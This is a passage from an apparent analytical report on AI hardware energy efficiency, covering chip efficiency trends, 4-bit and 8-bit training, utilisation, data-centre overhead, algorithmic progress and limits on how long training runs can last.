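| B200 | Late 2024 | 2.25e15 | 1,000 W | 2.25e12 | 26% a year |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.25e15 | 1,100 W | 2.0e12 | 9% lower |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 4e15 | 1,800–2,300 W (unofficial) | 1.7e12–2.2e12 | None over the B200 |

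*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content, gives matching figures for three of these chips: 14.14 joules per trillion operations for the P100, 1.28 for the A100 and 0.44 for the B200.

The largest gain came with the V100, the first chip with matrix units, which did almost six times as much computation as the P100 at the same rated power. No later generation improved efficiency by as much as 30% a year. From the V100 to the B200, efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, or 27% a year.

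The step from the H100 to the B200 is a good illustration. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast and has 1.43 times the rated power:

2.27 ÷ 1.43 = 1.59

The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and the B200 in late 2024, so a 1.59-fold gain over those two years works out to 26% a year. EPRI's figure of 27% is slightly higher than the rate calculated from its own inputs, but the difference is too small to matter.

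Nvidia achieved this gain without a new generation of manufacturing process. Each of the B200's two dies is only 14% faster than the H100's single die but uses 29% less power. Lower voltages and clock speeds probably explain part of the improvement, along with better design. If so, Nvidia got more computation per watt partly by using more silicon, which buyers paid for in the price of the chip.

Progress in 16-bit efficiency seems to have stopped after the B200. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis finds that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200, another version of Blackwell, in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit, even though Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process. Dean had forecast 6e15 FLOP/s for Rubin at 16 bits, but the hardware news site Wccftech reproduces an Nvidia table that lists 4e15.

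Rubin's rated power is less certain. AgentWiki, a weak source, lists about 1.8 kilowatts in one operating mode and 2.3 in another. If those figures are right, Rubin performs no more 16-bit computation per watt than the B200, and possibly less. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would be 1.7 to 2.2 times as efficient as the B200, a gain of 30–47% a year over two years. Nvidia has evidently devoted most of Rubin's resources to low-precision formats, so 16-bit comparisons increasingly understate progress for developers who can train with fewer bits.

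Comparable figures for other manufacturers are harder to find. EPRI reports that Google's TPU v6 is 67% more energy efficient than the TPU v5e, which became generally available 13 months earlier. That is about 60% a year, but a single comparison between two chips is weak evidence of a trend. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) listed Meta's MTIA as the most efficient accelerator, at 2.1e12 FLOP/s per watt. That was about 50% more than the H100, so the chip that dominates frontier training isn't necessarily the most energy efficient.

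### Why the long-run estimates disagree

Computers in general used to gain energy efficiency faster than AI chips do now. Jonathan Koomey found that computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000, or grew 55% a year, a pattern now known as Koomey's law. Since 2000 the doubling time has been about 2.6 years, or 30% growth a year.

Large scientific computers have improved at about the same rate. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient system on the Green500 list performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in 2013 and 65.4 billion in 2023, an increase of 31% a year. The latest lists in that study showed little further improvement.

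The two most common estimates of growth in computation per watt for AI hardware are 26% and 40%. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023) based the 26% estimate on 47 GPUs that were in use between 2010 and 2023. The large sample makes the interval narrow, but the sample includes more than the leading chips. Ho and colleagues describe the estimate as a trend for 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out most of the benefit of matrix units. The 40% estimate measures 16-bit speed with matrix units. It covers only nine widely used AI chips, so its interval is wide, from 30% to 60%. Epoch AI was still using roughly 40% in September 2026.

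Two studies from 2026 found faster growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and found that the 16-bit operations per watt of each year's best chip grew by 55% a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* found that energy per 16-bit operation falls by 31% a year, which is equivalent to a 45% annual rise in efficiency (1 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.45).

| Source | Sample | Period | Gain a year |
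|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law | Computers in general | 1950–2000 | 55% |
| Koomey's law, later trend | Computers in general | Since 2000 | 30% |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 47 GPUs, 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 26% (23–29%) |
| *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* | Most efficient supercomputer | 2013–2023 | 31% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading AI clusters, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 34% (25–43%) |
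| Epoch AI | Nine leading AI chips, 16-bit | From 2016 or 2019 | 40% (30–60%) |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit | 2016–2024 | 45% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia's best chip each year, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 55% |

The estimates differ mainly because some samples include the jump in 2017 and others don't. From the P100 to the H100, efficiency grew by nearly 60% a year. Starting one chip later, with the V100, lowers the rate to 26%. Both 2026 studies include the jump. EPRI gives two start years for the nine-chip sample, 2019 in the text and 2016 in a caption. If 2016 is correct, the jump probably accounts for much of the difference between 40% and 26%.

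The trend measured by Del Sozzo and colleagues includes another gain that Nvidia can't repeat. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speed for earlier years. The authors estimate that 16-bit hardware and matrix units combined raised speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that equals about 14% a year, and removing it reduces their 55% to about 37%, though this correction is crude.

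They defend counting matrix units as ordinary progress on the grounds that the units perform most AI computation and leaving them out would understate what users gained. That is a good argument for a history of the chips but a weaker one for a forecast, which depends on whether another improvement of that size is coming.

About 26% a year is the best-supported growth rate for a projection that holds the number format fixed at 16 bits. Efficiency growth could still average 40% a year for five years if another source added a further 1.6x to 1.7x in total, which a change of number format might do. A forecaster who starts from 40% and then adds the benefit of a new format therefore risks counting the same gain twice.

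### Claims of tenfold and larger gains

Nvidia advertises much larger improvements. It claimed that the B200 was 25 times as efficient as the H100 for certain kinds of inference (running a finished model). A datasheet from PNY, which sells Nvidia hardware, shows Rubin producing ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the B200. That result is for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with about 4,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output.

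Inference can improve this much because it often uses only a small part of a chip's peak speed. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory. When the chip serves few users at once, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Rubin has about 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB200 and faster connections between chips, which reduces this idle time. Using 4-bit numbers also reduces the amount of data the chip must read. The measured gain also depends on how fast each user receives tokens, and a manufacturer can choose conditions in which the older chip does badly.

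Training leaves much less of the chips' peak speed unused. The chips process large batches of text, so they use each parameter many times after reading it. Large runs already achieve 30–40% of peak speed, so removing every delay could raise output by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 at most. EPRI therefore recommends comparing chips by peak performance for large-scale training.

Nvidia's claims for training are smaller, and they measure speed per chip. The highest speed claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, is 3.5 times Blackwell's speed with 4-bit numbers, compared with five times for inference. According to PNY's datasheet, training DeepSeek-R1 takes a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200s. If each Rubin chip has 1.8 to 2.3 times the rated power of a B200, those chips would use about half the power in total, a gain of 1.7x to 2.2x per watt. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an independent analysis, predicts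 that a rack of Rubin chips will run most unmodified workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its predecessor, without adjusting for any increase in power.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this inference gain carries over to reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to make its attempts, but it does little for pre-training.

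### Power per H100-equivalent at real sites

Data sheets leave out overhead, so comparing whole sites is a useful check on them. Dividing a site's power capacity by its number of H100-equivalents gives the watts needed for one H100's worth of computing.

| System | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 10.2 kW | 8 | 1,275 |
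| Colossus, March 2025 | 300 MW | 200,000 | 1,500 |
| Abilene, as planned in 2025 | 1.2 GW | 910,000 | 1,320 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | Just under 1 GW | 1.5 million | At most 670 |
| Nvidia's Rubin design, 16-bit | 100 MW | 160,000 | 620 |
| Nvidia's Rubin design, 8-bit | 100 MW | 350,000 | 280 |
| Hyperion, planned for early 2028 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 million | 405 |

The server figure excludes cooling and much of the network. Epoch AI estimates 1,700 W per H100 for a complete facility. In the Abilene row, each of the planned 400,000 Blackwell chips is assumed to be worth 2.27 H100s.

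Colossus 2 is the best 2026 case because the Epoch AI dashboard that describes the largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt also gives Colossus 2's computing capacity. By these estimates, it needs 670 W per H100-equivalent, less than half as much as an H100 facility. That is a bigger improvement than the B200's 1.59x would produce. If all its chips were B200s, it would have about 660,000 of them at 1,500 W each, or 1.5 times their rated power, compared with 2.1 to 2.4 times for H100 facilities. Newer servers may have less overhead, the site may contain more efficient chips, or the estimates of power and computing capacity may not cover exactly the same equipment. The 670 W figure is therefore probably optimistic.

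Even so, the annual improvement is modest. The H100 began shipping about four years before the Colossus 2 estimate, so the fall from 1,500–1,700 W to 670 W is an improvement of 22–26% a year. Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips implies a similar rate. It allows 2,500 W per chip for the whole site, and each chip does about as much 16-bit computation as four H100s, which is an improvement of 25–29% a year over an H100 facility. Dean forecast a fall from 1,300 W in 2023 to 700 W in 2026, an improvement of 23% a year, followed by 550 W in 2027. All three results fit the 26% trend better than the 40% one.

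H100-equivalents become an unreliable unit with Rubin because the conversion depends heavily on the number format. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s at either 16 or 8 bits, but a Rubin chip is worth four at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8. The choice of format can therefore halve the apparent power requirement. This may be one reason why Meta's planned Hyperion data centre looks so efficient. Another is that its power figure comes from a 2025 plan while the computing estimate dates from November 2026, and Meta may have enlarged the site in between.

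Amazon's Trainium 2 doesn't appear to deliver more computation per watt than the H100. EPRI lists the first phase of Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, at 450 MW for 400,000 chips, or 1,125 W per chip. Dean estimated that Anthropic had access to about 360,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, including a cluster of 400,000 Trainium 2 chips. Each chip is therefore equivalent to at most 0.9 H100s, and the site needs at least 1,250 W per H100-equivalent.

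### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must release at least this much heat, known as Landauer's bound:

energy = k × T × ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the bound is about 3e-21 joules. An H100 uses more than 200 million times as much for one 16-bit operation, although each operation erases many bits.

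Practical chips can't get close to this bound. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could become. They considered 4-bit operations, because these need the least energy, and began with the transistors. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably, so they allowed 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules per switch. A simple 4-bit multiplier contains about 300 transistors, of which around 30 switch in each operation. Control circuits and other overhead could raise the number that switch to 3,000. Multiplying the energy per switch by the number of switches gives the transistors' energy per operation.

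The wires need a separate calculation:

wire energy per operation = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Here the researchers allow for capacitance up to ten times lower than today's, wires between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, and voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They leave out leakage through idle transistors. With an older transistor design, leakage in a chip the size of the H100 could have reached 520 watts, but modern designs reduce it to about 0.01 watts.

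They then drew random values from each range many times and combined the results. The central estimate is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent to 2.9e14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction.

The assumption about bits is debatable, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a real chip's speed rather than quadrupling it. Comparing at 4 bits avoids this problem. The B300 performs 1.4e16 4-bit operations a second at 1,100 W, and the central estimate is about 370 times that efficiency. Either way, efficiency still has room to improve by a factor in the hundreds.

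How soon chips would reach the limit depends on the growth rate. These dates start from the H100 in late 2022:

| Limit relative to the H100 | Reached at 26% a year | Reached at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 41x (one standard deviation below) | 2039 | 2034 |
| 207x (central estimate) | 2046 | 2039 |
| 1,040x (one standard deviation above) | 2053 | 2043 |

If efficiency grows 26% a year, chips will be 6 times as efficient as the H100 by the end of 2030. At 40% a year, they will be 15 times as efficient. Both figures are well below even the low estimate of the physical limit, so that limit is very unlikely to constrain efficiency before then. The calculation excludes some technologies that might allow further gains, such as optical connections, computing inside the memory, and reversible circuits that recover energy instead of releasing it as heat, but it isn't safe to assume that any of these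 will contribute by 2030.

Progress could slow long before chips reach the limit, as it did for computers in general after 2000. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap that projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, with no fall in wire capacitance per unit length and a voltage of about 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, the energy needed to charge them would fall by a factor of 1.7 over 15 years, or less than 4% a year.

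On that roadmap, most of a 26% annual gain would have to come from chip design, which has some room to improve. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, whereas a bare 16-bit multiplier might need around 4,800. Many of the extra transistors support other number formats, and Ho and colleagues estimate the true overhead at roughly tenfold. Designers could remove some of it by building more specialized chips, but AI developers might later need something those chips can't do.

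## Gains from number formats, utilisation, facility overhead and algorithms

Besides using better chips, a developer can get more training out of each joule by using fewer bits per number, keeping the chips busier, cutting the power drawn by everything around them, or improving the algorithms. The gains from higher utilisation and lower overhead are limited. The Llama 3.1 405B run achieved about a sixth of the efficiency on its chips' data sheet, so perfect utilisation and zero overhead together could have raised its efficiency at most about sixfold. Using fewer bits per number raises the data-sheet figure itself, though measured gains fall well short of the specifications. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, without changing the energy per operation.

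### Why fewer bits save energy

An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, and moving it uses half the energy. The circuit that multiplies it is also much smaller, so designers can fit more multipliers into the same area. A chip can then do about twice as many operations per second at the same rated power. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, lists peak speeds for its Blackwell chips that are twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and four times as high with 4-bit numbers, or six times on the newer GB300. The ratio depends on how much silicon the designers give each format. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, going from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples the peak speed.

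The drawback of 4-bit training is rounding error. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, a number can be only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Training involves numbers of very different sizes, so the software divides each group of 16 by a shared scale factor before rounding. If the largest number in a group is 60 and the rest are near 1, dividing by 10 makes the largest fit, but the others become about 0.1 and round to zero. Most research on low-precision training is about limiting the error that such outliers cause.

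### What 8-bit training has delivered

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented large model trained mainly with 8-bit numbers. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the 8-bit format "theoretically doubles" the speed of the core multiplications. The team kept 16 or 32 bits for the parts most sensitive to rounding, including the attention calculations, the output layer and the master copy of the parameters. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training, a difference no larger than the normal variation between runs.

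8-bit training has sped up whole training runs by much less than a factor of two. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that it improved utilisation by 15% over 16-bit training for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) reports throughput gains of 6%, 8% and 16% for three configurations of the DeepSeek-V3 design. Its other comparisons imply that a more common 8-bit method was barely faster than 16-bit training and, in the largest configuration, possibly slower. These tests may understate the benefit because they did not overlap communication with computation, as production systems do. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports 4–19% more throughput for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

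A test on a small robotics model helps to explain the shortfall. In *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), individual matrix multiplications ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast with 8 bits, but training as a whole was only 13% faster. The general relation is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on the multiplications that speed up, and k is the factor by which they speed up. With k at 1.9, an overall gain of 13% means s was only about a quarter. Multiplication probably takes a larger share of the time when training a large language model. Even if the share were two-thirds, doubling the speed of the multiplications would make the run only 1.5 times as fast. Converting numbers between formats also takes time.

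Instability was the main obstacle to 8-bit training before DeepSeek-V3. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argued that earlier 8-bit methods were too unstable to save money, and cited DeepSeek's need to write custom code as confirmation. Nvidia's September 2025 report described 8-bit training as widely adopted.

All these studies measured speed, and the gains carry over to energy only if the chips draw about the same power in both formats.

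### Training with 4-bit numbers

Experiments with 4-bit pre-training have grown quickly, from about a billion parameters to more than 500 billion. The first study in the table, *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), reduced the loss gap on a small model from 0.94% to 0.59% by handling outliers better. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best features of several earlier methods. Nvidia then used NVFP4 for a full-scale product, which it describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

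| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | 0.59% | 16-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | 16-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | 16-bit |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, then slightly above 1.5% at the end | 8-bit |
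| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average | Short 16-bit segments |

None of the larger models used 4 bits throughout. Nvidia's researchers recommend keeping about 15% of the network, mostly the last layers, in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether a 4-bit method will work in a frontier run.

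Stochastic rounding helps make 4-bit training possible. Ordinary rounding turns 2.4 into 2 every time, and over trillions of tokens such errors can build up in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.4 into 2 60% of the time and into 3 40% of the time, so the average is still 2.4. Another technique, the random Hadamard transform, spreads an outlier across its neighbours before rounding.

The Nemotron result is the most relevant to frontier training, but its loss gap was measured least directly. Nvidia took the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched to 16 bits, and continued for another 74 billion tokens to see how far the loss fell, rather than training a second copy of the model in 16 bits. This can miss lasting damage from the earlier 4-bit training. The run also became unstable twice. Nvidia traced the first episode to a separate decision to add up some gradients (the calculated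 corrections to the parameters) with 16 bits instead of 32. It never found the cause of the second, but switching everything to 16 bits did not fix it, which suggests that the 4-bit format was not responsible.

The standard formula puts Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training compute at about 6.6e24 FLOP. Grok 4's estimated total training compute is about 75 times as large, so public evidence for 4-bit training still covers only runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

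Closing even a small gap in loss can take substantial extra compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 10%, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 9% more compute, and closing a gap of 1% about 24% more. If tenfold compute lowers the loss by only 5%, those increases roughly double. Agrusa and colleagues summarise work on scaling laws for low precision, which finds that rounding errors when the model makes its predictions act like a loss of parameters, while biased errors in the corrections made during training act like a loss of training data.

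The loss gap matters less if the model performs equally well on tasks. Nvidia's 4-bit, 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, although it did slightly worse at coding. Developers can close much of the loss gap by switching to 16 bits near the end of training.

There is less evidence on speed. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) reports that the main calculations ran 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast with 4 bits as with 8, but this excludes communication and parameter updates. The only measurement of a long run is in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in 4 bits. Training was about 20% faster than with 16 bits, although the hardware's peak speed is at least four times as high with 4 bits. If closing the loss gap took 9% more compute, the net gain would be only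 about 10%.

### What a change of format adds to annual growth

EPRI assumes that chips improve by 33% a year, the midpoint of the 26% and 40% estimates, and that a switch to 8 bits doubles efficiency once within five years. Together these give 1.33 × 2^(1/5), or about 1.53x a year, which EPRI reports as 52% and uses as its high scenario. Epoch AI also counted the switch as a doubling in its earlier forecast. EPRI cautions that developers may not get the full doubling, and later measurements support this.

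| Gain for the whole run | Added per year over five years | Combined with 33% from chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (peak specification) | 15% | 53% |
| 1.5x | 8% | 44% |
| 1.15x (about the gain for Ling-1T) | 3% | 37% |

Software should improve, so 1.15x is probably too low for 2030. But a full doubling would require nearly all training time to be spent on multiplications that speed up, and the rest of the system would have to keep pace. A total gain of about 1.5x from moving to 8 bits, and then partly to 4, seems a reasonable central assumption. Some developers had already taken part of that gain by 2025, so how much remains depends on which model a forecast starts from.

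Developers can't repeat this gain indefinitely, because going from 16 bits to 1 takes only four halvings and a 2-bit number has just four possible values. Since 4-bit training already needs higher precision in the most sensitive layers, another halving looks doubtful for pre-training.

Forecasts can easily count the gain from a lower-precision format twice. Peak speed per watt is 3.2 times higher on a B200 at 8 bits than on an H100 at 16 bits, but the chip contributes only 1.59x and the format change contributes the other doubling. A forecaster who treats the full 3.2x as chip progress and then adds a doubling for 8-bit training counts the format change twice. The error is larger for Rubin, which improved mainly in low precision. Comparing chips in the same format avoids it.

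### Utilisation

DeepSeek-V3 achieved slightly higher utilisation than the 30–40% usual for large runs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 39–44% on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The lower figure excludes attention calculations whose results the model never uses, so the choice of what to count can change reported utilisation by about a tenth.

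Both figures are shares of the 16-bit peak, even though most of the multiplications used 8 bits. As a share of the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only 19–22%. When a developer switches to 8 bits, the peak doubles, and utilisation falls unless actual speed doubles too. For example, a run at 40% of the 16-bit peak that becomes 15% faster after the switch reaches 23% of the 8-bit peak. A forecast that combines a full doubling from 8-bit training with a constant 40% utilisation assumes performance that large runs have not achieved.

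DeepSeek's figures show some of the reasons its chips ran below full speed. Different chips held different layers of the model and passed results from one to the next, so some sat idle at the start and end of each step. This idle time took up 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in a step, or about 10%. Communication used up more, since DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 just to move data between chips. To save memory, the system also discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later, which doesn't count as useful work.

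Hardware failures add to the losses, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the chance of a failure rises in proportion to cluster size. Larger clusters also have to move data further. Better software has to offset both effects before it can raise utilisation, which may be why EPRI finds no clear trend over time.

Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would give a 2.5-fold gain, equal to only 20% a year for five years. No large run could reach 100%, because chips will always spend some time on communication and recovery from failures. An improvement from 40% to 50% is more realistic and would add less than 5% a year over the same period.

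Reinforcement learning could lower utilisation, because generating the model's attempts leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. If pre-training ran at 40% of peak and generation at 10%, a run that divided its chip-time equally between them would average 25%. Delivered efficiency would fall by a factor of 1.6, cancelling about two years of chip progress at 26% a year. The 10% is illustrative, since utilisation during generation varies widely with the number of attempts run in parallel.

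Low precision also speeds up generation, but only modestly in the available tests. In *Jet-RL* (2026), 8-bit numbers made generation 1.07 to 1.33 times as fast across several models. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the training phase ran 1.41 times as fast but the whole reinforcement learning step only 1.16 times as fast, which suggests that generation took up at least two-thirds of the step. The researchers expect larger models to benefit more, although splitting a model across more chips reduced the gain.

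### Servers, cooling and power conversion

The network, fans and coordinating processors roughly double the power needed per H100. Eliminating all this server overhead would at most double efficiency, which EPRI equates to two or three years of normal chip progress.

Cooling and power conversion for the building add another 10–30%. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness, the facility's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. EPRI cites figures showing that the industry average fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. Large AI data centres are typically below 1.3, and Google reports 1.1. The ratio can't go below 1, so Google could save at most 9% of its power and less efficient operators around 20%.

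Removing both kinds of overhead would multiply efficiency by about 2.2 to 2.6:

2 × 1.1 = 2.2 and 2 × 1.3 = 2.6

Epoch AI's estimate of 1,700 W for a complete H100 facility gives 2.4, in the middle of that range. A 2.4x gain spread over five years would be 19% a year. A real facility could get only part of this, since chips need networking and cooling.

Newer designs may already have achieved much of the possible reduction in overhead. Nvidia allows 2,500 W of site power per Rubin chip, only 10–40% above the chip's unofficial rating. If that rating is right, little overhead is left to cut. The improvements of 22–29% a year found in earlier comparisons of whole sites already include this fall in overhead, so adding a separate gain for better servers would count it twice.

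### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in the power equation because the equation counts operations, whatever they achieve. A run of 1e27 FLOP on given hardware needs the same energy whether the algorithm is good or bad. A better algorithm gives the developer a more capable model for the same energy, or an equally capable one for less.

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. EPRI puts the power demand of its training run at around 3 MW, compared with 27 MW for Llama's. Nearly all of the compute saving came from using fewer operations per token in training, about 250 billion against 2,448 billion for Llama, which uses all its parameters for every token.

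The most common estimate, which EPRI also cites, is that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. If training compute also grows 4x a year, the combined effect is like growing compute 12x a year with unchanged algorithms. Other methods give an algorithmic gain of about 6x a year, and some give 16x to 60x.

Much of this spread could come from what each method holds fixed. A method based on prediction error mainly captures better architectures and training techniques. One based on benchmark scores also captures better data, improved post-training and the use of stronger models' outputs to train weaker ones. Comparisons between single models can give even more extreme results. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, so a tenfold saving in compute works out to about 250x a year. That figure mostly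 reflects Meta's choice of a conventional architecture and is not a sound basis for projections.

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2e25 FLOP in 2023. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, matching GPT-4 in 2028 would take 8e22 FLOP, or six and a half years on one H100 at 40% utilisation. At 6x a year it would take about 75 days, at 16x about 13 hours, and at 60x about a minute. The highest rates may describe how quickly other developers catch up with a new capability, but they are implausible as long-term trends.

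Whether algorithmic progress reduces demand for compute is also disputed. A developer with a fixed goal needs fewer chips when algorithms improve. EPRI adds that if the benefits of scaling level off at some point, better algorithms would bring that point closer. The opposing argument, often called the rebound effect, is that cheaper capability makes more uses worthwhile, so developers spend more on compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year over a long period in which algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. The largest US cloud companies also raised their planned AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January.

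This record is evidence against the idea that efficiency gains automatically reduce spending, but it doesn't show that the gains caused spending to rise. Investment was already rising, and the companies had other reasons to build. In the short term, better methods can also shrink the largest training runs, as they did with GPT-5, though OpenAI's total spending on research compute still increased.

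## How much longer training runs can become

A longer run needs less power for the same compute, although it uses just as much energy. For example, training Llama 3.1 405B over 180 days instead of 72 would have needed about 11 MW instead of 27 MW.

Longer runs have supplied up to a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a run that takes too long produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms.

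### How long runs have become

The measured growth in training duration depends on which models the sample includes. For notable models since 2010, EPRI finds growth of 1.26x a year, while a later Epoch AI estimate that excludes fine-tuned models is 1.2x. For 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at its release, Epoch AI finds 1.4x a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). The top-10 sample since 2018, which includes other kinds of model, gives about 1.5x.

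The lengths of individual runs suggest that most of this growth came before 2023. These are Epoch AI's figures for some of the largest language models:

| Model | Release | Training time, days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 38 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 |
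| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 |

Training time grew 1.9x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly changed from GPT-4 to Grok 3. EPRI estimates that Grok 3 trained for around 120 days, because xAI's cluster came online in early September and pre-training ended in early January. Even by that estimate, training time has grown only 1.13x a year since GPT-4. Falcon-180B is the exception, but it used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, so its long training time reflects a small cluster more than a large run.

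A trend line fitted to all the years since 2020 therefore averages a period of rapid growth with a period of little or no growth. Developers have disclosed the lengths of too few training runs to show that the growth has ended. Epoch AI's list ends in July 2025 with EXAONE 4.0, a much smaller model that LG trained for 133 days.

### The economic limit

A very long computation can finish sooner if it starts later on faster hardware. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a calculation that would take 41 months on today's machine finishes about three months sooner if its owner waits a year and buys a faster one. Any calculation shorter than 26 months finishes soonest if it starts at once.

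Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a certain date. It buys its chips when the run starts, L years before the deadline. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, those chips are worse than the ones on sale at the deadline by a factor of exp(−gL). The compute the developer gets by the deadline is therefore proportional to:

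L × exp(−gL)

Starting earlier adds computing time but makes the hardware worse for the whole run. The derivative of the expression is (1 − gL) × exp(−gL), which is zero when:

**L = 1 ÷ g**

A run longer than this uses less compute in total than a shorter one with the same budget and deadline. Here g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so growth of 1.35x a year means a g of 0.30. If the developer must also choose its algorithms at the start, it gains from waiting for better ones, and their rate of improvement adds to g. Budget growth also adds to g if the developer must buy all its chips at the start.

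| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last case, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, lets the developer buy chips as new money arrives. That removes most of the reason to wait for a bigger budget, but the run still uses the algorithms it started with.

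The 2022 estimates assume that algorithms improve about 1.7x a year, a rate based on image recognition. Epoch AI's later calculation uses 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware price-performance:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

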